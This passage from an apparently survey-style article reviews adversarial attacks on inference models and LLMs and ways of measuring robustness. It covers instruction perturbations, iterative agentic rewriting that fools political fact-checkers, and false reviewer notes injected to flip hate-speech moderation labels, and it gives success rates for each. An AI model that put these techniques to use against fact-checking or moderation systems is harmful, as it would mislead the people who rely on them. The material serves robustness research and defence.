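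Synonym replacement had the lowest success rate, 4.3%, although TextFooler had used it successfully against BERT. TextFooler tests many replacements against the victim model, while PromptAttack requests only one rewrite. The low rate therefore doesn't show that GPT-3.5 would withstand a more thorough search.

No single change reached a 20% success rate on these tasks, but the ensemble succeeded on 44.0% of MNLI pairs, 34.3% of RTE pairs and 40.4% of QNLI pairs because it needs only one of its nine versions to work. Adding examples raised these figures to 46.0%, 36.1% and 49.0%. The ready-made AdvGLUE examples succeeded only 25.3%, 23.1% and 22.0% of the time, so testing GPT-3.5 on those alone would have made it look much more robust.

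Part of the ensemble's success may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on its default settings, under which it can give different answers to the same input. Submitting the unedited text nine times would probably also "break" some pairs, and would be a useful baseline.

It's also doubtful that the attack relies on a model's special ability to find its own weaknesses. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on rewrites that a much smaller model, Llama 2 7B, had produced to attack itself. These succeeded on 35.4% of MNLI pairs, compared with 44.0% for GPT-3.5's own rewrites. On RTE, both sets succeeded on about 34% of pairs. Most of the effect seems to come from having nine varied rewrites, regardless of which model wrote them.

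A later variant, *SelfPrompt* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), makes the original label easier to establish. It starts from a database of facts such as "Alan Turing, field of work, logic", deliberately corrupts some of them, and turns each into a sentence. The model being tested rewrites each sentence to try to trigger its own errors, then classifies the result as true or false. Because there is no premise, this tests a model's knowledge as much as its inference. The rewrites lowered the accuracy of two Gemma 2 models by only 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points on biological and medical facts.

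### One altered instruction for every pair

PromptAttack needs new rewrites for each pair. In PromptRobust, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, the attacker leaves the pairs unchanged and searches for one altered instruction that maximizes the total loss over a dataset. Suppose a misspelt instruction raises the loss on the guitar pair from 0.1 to 1.2 and lowers it on a second pair from 0.7 to 0.5. The total rises from 0.8 to 1.7, so the attacker keeps the misspelling even though it helped with the second pair. Because each search ran through the data about 100 times on average, Zhu and colleagues used at most 1,000 pairs per NLI dataset, or 200 for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

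They wanted to imitate the slips of ordinary users as much as sabotage, and they made changes at four levels. Take the instruction "Decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or neither":

- At the character level, TextBugger and DeepWordBug misspell words, giving "Decide whehter the hypothesis follows".
- At the word level, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK replace them, giving perhaps "Decide whether the assumption follows".
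- At the sentence level, StressTest adds a phrase such as "and true is true", and CheckList adds ten random letters and digits.
- At the semantic level, GPT-4 writes versions in six other languages and Google's translator turns them back into English, which gives the sort of phrasing a non-native speaker might use.

An edit to the instruction can change the model's task, even though it doesn't affect whether a hypothesis follows from its premise. For example, one attack changed "choose between 'positive' and 'negative'" to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'". Five volunteers judged that at least 85% of a sample of altered instructions kept their original meaning. Zhu and colleagues then recalculated their results without the unacceptable instructions.

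The next table shows how much accuracy fell as a share of accuracy with the clean instruction, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. The first figure covers all altered instructions and the second only the acceptable ones. WNLI is a set of 71 pairs in which the answer depends on what a pronoun refers to.

| Attack | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 32% / 26% | 38% / 36% | 33% / 24% | 39% / 28% |
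| DeepWordBug | 18% / 18% | 40% / 41% | 25% / 22% | 31% / 26% |
| TextFooler | 32% / 27% | 50% / 47% | 37% / 26% | 41% / 27% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 34% / 34% | 52% / 45% | 40% / 28% | 41% / 28% |
| CheckList | 14% / 16% | 25% / 22% | 18% / 19% | 24% / 19% |
| StressTest | 10% / 11% | 23% / 18% | 17% / 18% | 20% / 19% |
| Translation | 22% / 11% | 40% / 35% | 42% / 28% | 49% / 36% |

Replacing words did the most damage on MNLI and QNLI, and translation did the most on RTE and WNLI. Removing the unacceptable instructions shrank many of the larger drops and halved the drop from translation on MNLI. Irrelevant additions did the least damage.

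These averages cover six models with very different results. Vicuna-13B lost 67% of its accuracy on MNLI, while GPT-4 gained slightly on instructions taken from attacks on ChatGPT. Even with clean instructions, Vicuna got only 13% of MNLI pairs right, far below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, presumably because many of its outputs weren't valid labels.

Altered instructions can make a model infer badly, or they can stop it from producing a label, which is a separate problem. Zhu and colleagues found that some altered instructions made a model give answers such as "None of the above choices". In the clearest case, they gave GPT-4 altered instructions together with AdvGLUE's altered pairs. GPT-4 got 74.1% of the AdvGLUE pairs for RTE right with a clean instruction, but none with TextFooler's instruction. Random guessing would get about half of a two-label task right, so GPT-4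 must have been swapping the labels or giving no usable answer. On MNLI, BERT-ATTACK's instruction lowered accuracy from 63.6% with the AdvGLUE pairs alone to 27.3%.

An altered instruction transfers much better between sentence pairs than between models. With instructions altered by BERT-ATTACK, ChatGPT lost an average of 34% of its accuracy across all the benchmark's tasks. When Zhu and colleagues tested the most damaging ones on Flan-T5-large and UL2, the average losses were 5% and 8%, respectively.

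### Where the model's focus goes, and what demonstrations do

To find out why altered instructions work as attacks, Zhu and colleagues scored each word of the input by how strongly it affects the loss. One method uses the size of the gradient for that word, and the other deletes the word and measures the change in loss, much as TextFooler does. They call these scores attention, but the scores are separate from the model's attention weights.

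With a clean instruction, the highest scores went to words that mattered for the answer, such as "lazy" in a film review. After an attack, they often went to the damaged part of the instruction. In one case, misspelling "Determine" as "Qetermine" drew the focus away from "awful". The shift can also help. In an entailment example, adding "and true is true" raised the scores of the label "not_entailment" and of the words "minnow" and "duck", and the model corrected its earlier mistake.

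This is suggestive, but the examples are hand-picked cases in which the answer changed. A misspelt word might shift the focus just as much when the answer stays right, in which case the shift wouldn't explain the error.

Demonstrations, which are solved examples placed after the instruction, gave more practical protection. When the instruction described the task, adding three demonstrations reduced the average drop on MNLI from 29% to 19%, on QNLI from 46% to 30%, and on RTE from 33% to 31%. On WNLI the drop rose from 36% to 37%, although Zhu and colleagues write that demonstrations helped on every dataset. When the instruction gave the model a role, such as an expert classifier, demonstrations helped on all four. They probably help because they show the task and the permitted labels even when the instruction is garbled, provided nobody has tampered with the examples too.

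Demonstrations are a less reliable defence when the attacker changes the sentence pairs. Xu and colleagues found that they cut the ensemble's success rate against GPT-3.5 on MNLI from about 49% to 39% but raised it on QNLI from 38% to 43%. Against Llama 2 7B, the success rate on MNLI rose from about 50% to 76%, apparently because the extra examples confused the model.

### Rewriting over several rounds

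In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) use a failed rewrite to improve the next one, which PromptAttack doesn't do. They attack systems that check political claims. These systems search for evidence and then decide whether it supports the claim, and that second step is NLI.

One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and a second copy uses the results of earlier rewrites to revise the first one's instructions. The attacker receives only "true" or "false" from the target and has at most ten tries. Each rewrite must also pass two similarity tests, a check by GPT-4o that the central assertion is the same, and a fluency check.

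Bethany and colleagues tried this on 500 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. "Fixed instructions" means that the rewriting model got up to ten tries but no advice from the second model:

| Target | Fixed instructions | Revised after each failure | Revised, with claims simplified first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact (GPT-4o-mini with web search) | 35.9% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ICL (Qwen2-VL-72B with web search) | 20.1% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
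| Perplexity's Sonar | 14.6% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ClaimBuster (older, matches keywords) | 95.0% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

Most of the success came from rewriting whole sentences and trying repeatedly. Learning from failures added between 2 and 10 points. Older word-level attacks reached at most 3.9% against the three modern systems, but the comparison is uneven because these attacks need confidence scores. Bethany and colleagues therefore ran them against a substitute RoBERTa model and transferred the results.

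It's hard to tell how many of these attacks succeeded because inference failed. Rewording a claim can also make the system retrieve worse evidence, and the attacker can't see which step went wrong. Much of the 97% success rate against ClaimBuster came from keyword searches that found nothing, because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer.

The successful rewrites were longer than the originals, harder to read and full of hedges such as "might" and "reportedly". These hedges can change the correct label, so the rewrites may not count as label-preserving attacks. The guitar premise entails "A man is playing an instrument", but it doesn't entail "A man is reportedly playing an instrument", because it mentions no report. Adding "reportedly" can also make a false political claim true. Bethany and colleagues set their similarity thresholds using human judgements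 of 200 other rewrites, but they didn't have people check the successful attacks.

The last column of the table shows a defence in which GPT-4o rewrites every incoming claim in plain language before the system checks it. This cut the attacks' success rate by about half or more on the modern systems. Since the rewriting removes vague qualifiers, the defence may work partly by restoring the original claim's meaning.

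A stricter test of meaning is available, and it is itself an NLI task. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, accept a rewritten question $q'$ only if it and the original $q$ entail each other:

$$\mathrm{Eq}(q, q') = \mathrm{Entail}(q \Rightarrow q') \wedge \mathrm{Entail}(q' \Rightarrow q)$$

This rule would reject both "selling" and "reportedly" in the guitar premise, changes that can pass when similarity scores are averaged. It would probably allow "busy" for "crowded".

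Sharma and colleagues give a model a fixed text and a question about it, and the attacker may reword only the question. The attack succeeds if an answer that was faithful to the text becomes unfaithful. In one of their methods, PAIR, an attacking model proposes a rewording, sees how it scored and tries again. Its score is

$$R = S_{\text{hall}} - \lambda\,(1 - S_{\text{eq}})$$

where $S_{\text{hall}}$ measures how unfaithful the answer is, $S_{\text{eq}}$ is 1 if the questions are equivalent and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is a large penalty. A second method, SECA, generates several rewordings each round, throws out any that fail the equivalence check and continues from the most damaging one.

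Against GPT-5-mini, PAIR turned 22% of faithful answers unfaithful on a set of general questions, and SECA turned 24%. On a set whose texts deliberately contradict common knowledge, PAIR turned 42% and SECA 70%. The second set is harder because the model has to follow the text even when it contradicts what the model learned in training, as it must in NLI when a premise is false. Word substitution did much worse under the same equivalence rule. Against Llama 3.1 8B on the general questions, two word-level methods succeeded 2% and 0% of the time, compared with 14% for PAIR.

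None of these models was assigning NLI labels, and a refusal could count as an unfaithful answer. Of SECA's successes against commercial models, 23% involved refusing or hedging and 29% involved a bad inference from the right evidence. The equivalence check also depends on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which could misjudge the same subtle rewordings as the model under attack. Two people checked 150 examples and agreed with it moderately well on equivalence (kappas of 0.68 and 0.64) and better on whether an answer was faithful (0.80 and 0.86).

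## Attacks built from logic and tests written by people

An attacker who rewords a sentence has to check afterwards whether the correct label has changed. Rules of logic let the attacker choose the label first and then make an edit that should produce it. People can similarly write a new hypothesis to fit a chosen label. Both methods aim to expose models that get ordinary pairs right by using shortcuts, which are common in NLI datasets.

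### Shortcuts in the training data

Classifiers can often predict whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, which should not be possible. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always giving the most frequent label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural classifier and got 69% and about 55% on the same two datasets. Across ten datasets, it did better than always giving the most frequent label on six.

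The clues, called annotation artefacts, come from the crowdworkers' habits. To write a true caption quickly, workers could replace a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument", an example given by Gururangan and colleagues. For a false caption, they could use "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. For one that might be true, they often added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly tied to the entailment label.

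The guitar pair is therefore a poor test by itself. Poliak and colleagues counted 20 uses of "instrument" in a set of SNLI hypotheses, and 90% were in entailment pairs. A classifier could label "A man is playing an instrument" correctly without ever learning what a guitar is. This pair would catch it:

- Premise: "A man is asleep on a crowded street."
- Hypothesis: "A man is playing an instrument."

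The label is contradiction, but a classifier that relies on "instrument" would choose entailment.

Models that read both sentences also seem to use these clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models got 93.4% of SNLI's easy pairs right and 72.7% of the hard ones, though the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons too. Removing the easy pairs from the training data can create new clues. For example, if every contradiction containing "no" were removed, "no" would become a clue to the other two labels. Removing the easy pairs would also take out real facts that models can learn from, such as that a dog is an animal. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026)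 again uses a hypothesis-only classifier to expose the clues.

A second shortcut is the one already seen with universal triggers, choosing entailment when the two sentences share many words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for it with HANS, a set of pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Here is one:

- Premise: "The doctors visited the lawyer."
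- Hypothesis: "The lawyer visited the doctors."

The hypothesis doesn't follow, since the lawyer may never have returned the visit. MNLI does little to teach a model this, because its training data contain 2,158 pairs in which the shortcut works and only 261 in which it fails.

HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates, and half of the pairs are entailments. It also tests two narrower versions of the shortcut. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when "The senator near the lawyer danced" is paired with "The lawyer danced". In the other, the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, such as "The actor slept" from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist".

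A BERT-base classifier that got 84% on MNLI labelled at least 95% of the HANS entailments correctly. On the pairs where the shortcut fails, its accuracy was 16% for shared words, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for clauses, compared with 50% for guessing. It got none of the simple swaps right, such as the one with the doctors and the lawyer. Crowdworkers got only 76% of a sample right, so some of the sentences are hard for people too. But they did about equally well on both labels, which suggests that they weren't using the shortcut.

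Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to almost 100%. McCoy and colleagues then left some templates out of training to test whether the improvement extended to them. BERT got 93% on one unseen template, in which "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" does not entail "The senator saw the actor". In another, "The authors were supported by the tourists" does entail "The tourists supported the authors", and BERT's accuracy fell from 100% before the extra training to 0% after it. The extra data still contained passive premises whose hypotheses did not follow, so BERT had probably replaced one shortcut with another.

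### Broader and narrower words

Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *NatLogAttack*, generate edits with natural logic, which works directly on ordinary sentences instead of translating them into formulas. Natural logic tracks whether a sentence stays true when a broader or narrower word replaces one of its words. Negation reverses the answer:

| Original sentence | Replacement | Does the new sentence follow? |
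|---|---|---|
| A man is playing a guitar | "instrument" (broader) | Yes |
| A man is playing an instrument | "guitar" (narrower) | No |
| Nobody is playing a guitar | "instrument" (broader) | No |
| Nobody is playing an instrument | "guitar" (narrower) | Yes |

Write $P$ for the premise, $H$ for the hypothesis, $H^*$ for the edited hypothesis and $\models$ for "entails". To keep an entailment label, the attacker uses the fact that entailment carries over from one step to the next:

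$$P \models H \;\text{ and }\; H \models H^* \;\Rightarrow\; P \models H^*$$

In the guitar pair, replacing "man" with the broader "person" gives "A person is playing an instrument", which still follows from the premise. If the premise is "There are no guitarists on the street" and the hypothesis is "Nobody on the street is playing a guitar", the attacker has to replace "guitar" with a narrower term, such as "electric guitar". The broader "instrument" would change the label to neutral, because somebody might be playing a drum.

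The attack automates these choices. A parser checks whether each word's context reverses the direction, as "nobody" does. WordNet, a database of word meanings, supplies broader and narrower terms. The attack can also insert or delete descriptions, since "a tall man" is narrower than "a man". A small language model then selects up to 100 of the most natural-sounding candidates, and the attack tries them on the victim in order. If they all fail, it starts again from the candidate for which the victim's confidence in the correct label was lowest, for up to 500 attempts.

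Label-flipping attacks use different edits. They turn entailment into contradiction by adding a negation or swapping in a word that excludes the original, as "bird" excludes "dog". They can turn contradiction into entailment by putting "It is not true that" in front of the hypothesis. They try to turn entailment into neutral by narrowing the hypothesis, but logic doesn't guarantee the result. Narrowing "instrument" to "guitar" leaves the guitar pair an entailment, and narrowing it to "violin" makes it a contradiction under SNLI's convention. Only some narrower hypotheses, such as "A tall man is playing an instrument", are neutral.

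Human checks are therefore still necessary. Zheng and Zhu count an attack as successful only if it fools the model and most of the crowdworkers who label the new pair (at least three) choose the intended label. These are their results against BERT-base:

| Attack | SNLI success | SNLI queries | MNLI success | MNLI queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Label kept* | | | | |
| NatLogAttack | 35.7% | 42.8 | 39.7% | 50.1 |
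| TextFooler | 34.5% | 58.4 | 37.3% | 74.7 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 31.6% | 76.4 | 37.4% | 86.5 |
| *Label flipped by NatLogAttack* | | | | |
| Entailment to contradiction | 37.9% | 1.0 | 33.2% | 1.4 |
| Entailment to neutral | 57.5% | 2.9 | 50.3% | 4.7 |
| Contradiction to entailment | 33.4% | 1.0 | 34.2% | 1.1 |

TextFooler looks far weaker here than in its original tests, where it left BERT with 4% accuracy on SNLI. The setups differ, but much of the gap probably comes from counting only valid edits here. When the label stays the same, NatLogAttack does only slightly better than the older attacks on SNLI and MNLI. Its lead is clearer on MED, a dataset designed to test reasoning with broader and narrower terms, where it succeeded 56.9% of the time and TextFooler 47.3%.

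Zheng and Zhu conclude that models are more vulnerable when the label flips. The query counts support this, but the success rates support it only for changes from entailment to neutral. On MED, even those attacks succeeded less often (50.9%) than label-preserving ones. The low query counts make sense because a label-flipping attack succeeds if the model keeps its old answer, which is likely when nearly all the words are unchanged. For instance, RoBERTa wrongly judged that "Many aliens drank some coke" entails "Many aliens drank some alcohol". The intended label was contradiction, though one could argue for neutral, since the aliens may have drunk both.

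Flipped labels may also have fooled the models more often than the table suggests. The successful attacks took an average of 1.0 queries, so they worked on the first attempt. If the first edit had simply failed to fool the model on the other pairs, a later edit should have worked on some of them and raised the average. In many of the failures, therefore, the edit probably fooled BERT but the crowdworkers rejected its intended label.

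### Rules such as modus tollens

Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues (2023), in *LogicAttack*, leave the words mostly alone and build new problems out of whole sentences. They start from an entailment pair that the model gets right, with premise $p$ and hypothesis $h$, and put both into a rule of propositional logic, the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not". Modus tollens is the rule that if $p$ implies $h$, and $h$ is false, then $p$ is false:

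$$(p \rightarrow h) \wedge \neg h \;\vdash\; \neg p$$

Applied to the guitar pair, it gives:

- New premise: "If a man is playing a guitar on a crowded street, then a man is playing an instrument. No man is playing an instrument."
- New hypothesis: "No man is playing a guitar on a crowded street."

The correct label is entailment, and it would hold even if the original annotators had been wrong about the pair, because the new premise states the link between guitars and instruments. The label does depend on correct negations, which GPT-3 wrote. One of the researchers checked 500 of them and found that about 98% were correct.

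Nakamura and colleagues made eight attacks from six such rules. A ninth attack negates the hypothesis, which should change entailment to contradiction. The table shows attack success rates on SNLI for four of the nine, with averages over all nine. Constructive dilemma combines two pairs. If $p_1$ implies $h_1$, $p_2$ implies $h_2$, and either $p_1$ or $p_2$ is true, then either $h_1$ or $h_2$ is true. Destructive dilemma uses the same two implications to infer "not $p_1$ or not $p_2$" from "not $h_1$ or not $h_2$".

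| Model | Constructive dilemma | Destructive dilemma | Modus tollens | Negated hypothesis | Average, SNLI | Average, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, one dataset | 34.7% | 93.6% | 99.7% | 1.1% | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, four datasets | 3.9% | 30.2% | 94.1% | 3.2% | 56.2% | 59.9% |
| BART-large, four datasets | 0.1% | 24.9% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 48.7% | 58.3% |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.6% | 87.3% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
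| GPT-3 | 34.7% | 90.4% | 97.8% | 35.0% | 59.7% | 51.7% |
| ChatGPT | 11.3% | 46.7% | 96.3% | 15.4% | 32.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4 | 9.0% | 18.8% | 50.6% | 9.7% | 20.0% | 41.4% |

GPT-4 resisted best on average, but modus tollens still fooled it about half the time on SNLI and 72.3% of the time on MNLI.

The low rates in the table don't necessarily show logical ability. Constructive dilemma contains no negation, its premise and hypothesis share most of their words, and the right answer is entailment, so a model that relied on word overlap would get it right. Destructive dilemma has the same structure with four negations, and every model did worse on it. A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction would fail there and on modus tollens, but would do well on negated hypotheses, where contradiction is correct. The results for the classifiers and FLAN-T5 are close to this pattern.

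The wording of the prompt also made the GPT models look worse. The instruction was to answer "entailment" if the two sentences "agree with each other", which describes the task loosely. Nakamura and colleagues then added three demonstrations, all ordinary pairs with no "if" or "either". On what appear to be the same SNLI attacks, the average success rate fell from 60% to 20% for GPT-3, from 33% to 16% for ChatGPT and from 20% to 11% for GPT-4. Since the demonstrations taught no logic, they probably helped by clarifying the labels. For modus tollens, the rate fell from 51% to 12% against GPT-4 but only from 96% to 91% against ChatGPT, so ChatGPT seems to have struggled with the rule itself.

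Training on attack examples made the classifiers more resistant. After RoBERTa-large trained on about 9,000 of them, the attack success rate fell from 56.1% to 0.7%, and accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs held at 91.6%. But the test used the same rules as the training, and BERT's failures on unseen HANS templates are a reason to doubt that RoBERTa had learned to reason with "if" and "not" in general.

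### People as attackers

Rules and templates produce stiff sentences and expose only the weaknesses their designers thought of. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to find other weaknesses. The resulting dataset, ANLI, took three rounds to collect.

A worker received a premise a few sentences long and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The model labelled the pair immediately, and the worker saw the probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people labelled the pair, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. Nie and colleagues dropped pairs on which the writer and the checkers still differed. They then trained a new model on the round's data, and the next group of workers had to fool that model.

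One premise describes melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, "by contrast with ranged weapons". The worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The model chose entailment, but the label is contradiction. Word overlap may well have caused the error.

| Round | Model to fool | Average tries | Model errors before checking | Errors confirmed |
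|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 3.4 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, with fact-checking data and round 1 added | 6.4 | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, with round 2 added | 6.4 | 17.5% | 8.6% |

The models became harder to fool after the first round. The rate of confirmed errors in the third round would probably have been lower without the new kinds of text it added, such as news and fiction, since the rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9%. In the last two rounds, the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors, so people trying to fool a model also write many pairs with a doubtful label.

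The test sets contain 3,200 pairs in total, all confirmed errors. Nie and colleagues sorted 500 development pairs from each round by the inference they require. More than half in every round needed reasoning or outside facts. Numbers, mostly dates and ages, mattered in over 30% of pairs in the first two rounds but in far fewer in the third, when workers turned more to wordplay and word meanings. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later labelled all three development sets by a finer scheme in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, to find out which types of inference are hardest for models.

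Even writers trying to defeat a model leave clues to the correct label in their hypotheses. A RoBERTa classifier given only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds, where guessing would give 33%. One given the premises too scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, so the premises added less than three points in the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues take this small gain as a sign of how difficult the pairs are.

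ANLI may be hard mainly for the models that workers had to fool. The BERT model from round 1 scores 0% on that round's test set because the set contains only pairs that this model got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary data, scores 47.6%. The later rounds put RoBERTa at a disadvantage instead. It is clearly better than BERT on MNLI (91.0% and 86.0%), but when both train on all the data, they score nearly the same on round 2 (48.9% and 48.3%) and round 3 (44.4% and 43.5%). XLNet, which was never a target, beats both on those rounds.

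Nie and colleagues tried to limit this effect in rounds 2 and 3 by picking a RoBERTa model at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of just one. These models still scored well below chance on the pairs collected against them, which suggests that RoBERTa models share weaknesses. Much of the difficulty of round 1 also carries over to a different model, since RoBERTa scored 47.6% on that round, far below its 92.6% on SNLI. Training on ANLI improved RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on a set of numerical reasoning problems that nobody had built against these models.

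The reply is a better defense of ANLI as training data and as a source of real errors than as a ranking of models. When ANLI is used to test a large language model, it is a transfer attack, like AdvGLUE, so a high score doesn't show that the model would withstand workers who were trying to fool it. Testing that would require collecting a new round against the model itself, which Nie and colleagues propose doing whenever the old rounds become too easy.

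## How the damage is measured

Researchers report the results of attacks in four main ways, and these can rank the same two models differently. Say a test has $n$ pairs, and a model gets $c$ of them right before the attack and $a$ right afterwards. The attack turns $b$ right answers wrong. It may also turn $g$ wrong answers right by luck, so $a = c - b + g$. The four measures are

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{b}{c}, \qquad \text{post-attack accuracy} = \frac{a}{n}$$

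$$\text{absolute drop} = \frac{c-a}{n}, \qquad \text{relative drop} = 1-\frac{a}{c}$$

Here are two invented models on 100 pairs:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 60% | 90% |
| Post-attack accuracy | 42% | 60% |
| Absolute drop | 18 points | 30 points |
| Relative drop | 30% | 33% |
| Attack success rate if $g = 0$ for both | 30% | 33% |
| Attack success rate if $g = 6$ for the small model only | 40% | 33% |

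The small model loses less accuracy in both absolute and relative terms, but the large one is still right more often under attack. Post-attack accuracy matters most to someone choosing a model to check claims, because it measures how often the model's answers will be right. But it is a poor measure of resistance, because the large model started 30 points ahead. The attack success rate adjusts for that lead by counting only answers the model got right before the attack.

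The small model's loss also looks worse when accuracy is compared with chance. Guessing among three labels gets about 33% right, so the small model started 27 points above chance and kept only 9 of them, while the large model kept 27 of its 57. This comparison makes sense for a garbled instruction, which may leave a model guessing, but less so for an attack tailored to each premise-hypothesis pair, which can push accuracy far below chance, as TextFooler did with BERT.

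### Relative drop and attack success rate

Zhu and colleagues call the relative drop the performance drop rate (PDR). For an attack $A$ that turns the instruction $P$ into $A(P)$, they define it as

$$\mathrm{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathcal{M}\big[f_\theta([A(P),x]),\,y\big]}{\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathcal{M}\big[f_\theta([P,x]),\,y\big]}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. They chose a relative measure because their models and tasks start from very different scores.

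The PDR is unreliable when the starting score is low, because it can't rise above 1 but has no lower limit. When Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B instructions that BERT-ATTACK had altered to lower Flan-T5-large's accuracy, the average PDR was −1.39, meaning that accuracy rose by 139% on average. Vicuna presumably gave so few right answers to the original instructions on some datasets that a few more raised its score by a large percentage. One such model can distort an average across several.

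The relative drop equals the attack success rate when $g = 0$. This is always true if the attacker leaves alone the items that the model already got wrong and counts them as still wrong. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models label posts as hateful or normal, then are given a false note in which a human reviewer argues for the wrong label. The accuracy of Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, fell from 65.02% to 59.80% on hateful posts in one dataset. That is a relative drop of 8.03%, which equals the share of its right answers that flipped.

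In a table on defences, the same model scores 64.19% on those posts under the same attack, probably because that table also gives credit for posts the model got wrong before the attack and right under it. The relative drop is then only 1.3%, although the attack flipped just as many right answers. A paper therefore has to state which rule it uses. Lu and colleagues score Gemma by one rule and another model by the other in the same table.

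None of the four measures captures changes in confidence that leave the label the same. On a two-label task, an attack that lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.51 counts as doing no damage, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a success. Lu and colleagues therefore also counted answers that stayed correct but whose probability changed by more than 0.15. These made up 6.5% of the answers that stayed correct on hateful posts and 11.2% on normal ones.

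### Models that favour one label

A model that answers "entailment" to every pair has an attack success rate of zero, because no edit can change its answer. Few models are that extreme, but a strong preference for one label can still pass for robustness. Lu and colleagues ran into this when they compared three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of models from Alibaba, on two datasets. The attacked figures are for a note that gives both a misleading rule and a misleading reason:

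| Model | Clean, first dataset | Attacked, first dataset | Clean, second dataset | Attacked, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 64.8% | 42.6% | 59.4% | 44.6% |
| 4 billion | 74.5% | 24.3% | 69.0% | 16.9% |
| 9 billion | 78.8% | 19.6% | 71.4% | 12.6% |

Under attack, the smallest model labeled roughly nine posts in ten hateful. It got 80.13% of the hateful posts and 5.04% of the normal ones right in the first dataset, and 88.27% and 0.89% in the second. Because half the posts were hateful, this tendency alone kept its accuracy above 40%, so it appears to resist the attacks best by a wide margin. The same tendency doesn't explain why the 4-billion-parameter model also beat the 9-billion one, because both gave more balanced answers.

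Overall accuracy can also make a defence look more effective than it is. When Lu and colleagues put a correct reviewer's note before the false one, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first dataset rose from 22% to 54%. Its accuracy rose from 38% to almost 100% on hateful posts but only from 6% to 8% on normal posts, because the model called nearly everything hateful when given both notes.

The simplest safeguard is to report accuracy separately for each label, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS. Macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, also helps because it penalises both missed cases and false alarms. If two labels are equally common, a model that always gives the same one has 50% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 33%.

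### Attacks and budgets that favour one model

The PromptRobust results give an idea of how much attacks designed for one model understate another model's weakness. Instructions altered to fool Flan-T5-large reduced its accuracy by an average of 13%. The most damaging instructions altered to fool ChatGPT reduced Flan-T5-large's accuracy by about 3%, averaged over the seven attack methods. For UL2, the figures were 8% and about 2%.

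GPT-4 was tested only on adversarial instructions built against other models. Its performance fell by an average of 8%, more than UL2's did on such instructions, perhaps because GPT-4 is more closely related to ChatGPT. On the four NLI datasets, GPT-4's performance fell by only about 2%. That may reflect real resistance, but UL2's results show that a model can lose 2% to attacks built against other models and still lose more to attacks built against itself.

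A fixed attack can favour one model even if nobody designed it to target another. In the moderation study, GPT-5.1 did worst when the reviewer's note contained both the misleading rule and the misleading reason. Gemini 2.5 did worst with the rule alone, scoring 43.7% on the first dataset, compared with 51.6% with both. Testing only the combined note would have made Gemini look about eight points more robust on that dataset.

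The query budget can also change which model looks more robust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 queries per pair are enough to flip 30% of a small model's correct answers and 15% of a large one's. With 500 queries, the figures might be 35% and 50%, because the large model starts out more confident and the search needs more queries to change its answers. Testing only at 20 queries would suggest that size helps, while testing only at 500 would suggest the opposite. Reporting the success rate at several budgets avoids this problem.

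The same number of queries usually costs more on a large model than on a small one, so an attacker with a fixed budget can make fewer of them. This gives the large model some practical protection, but it doesn't mean the model is better at inference.

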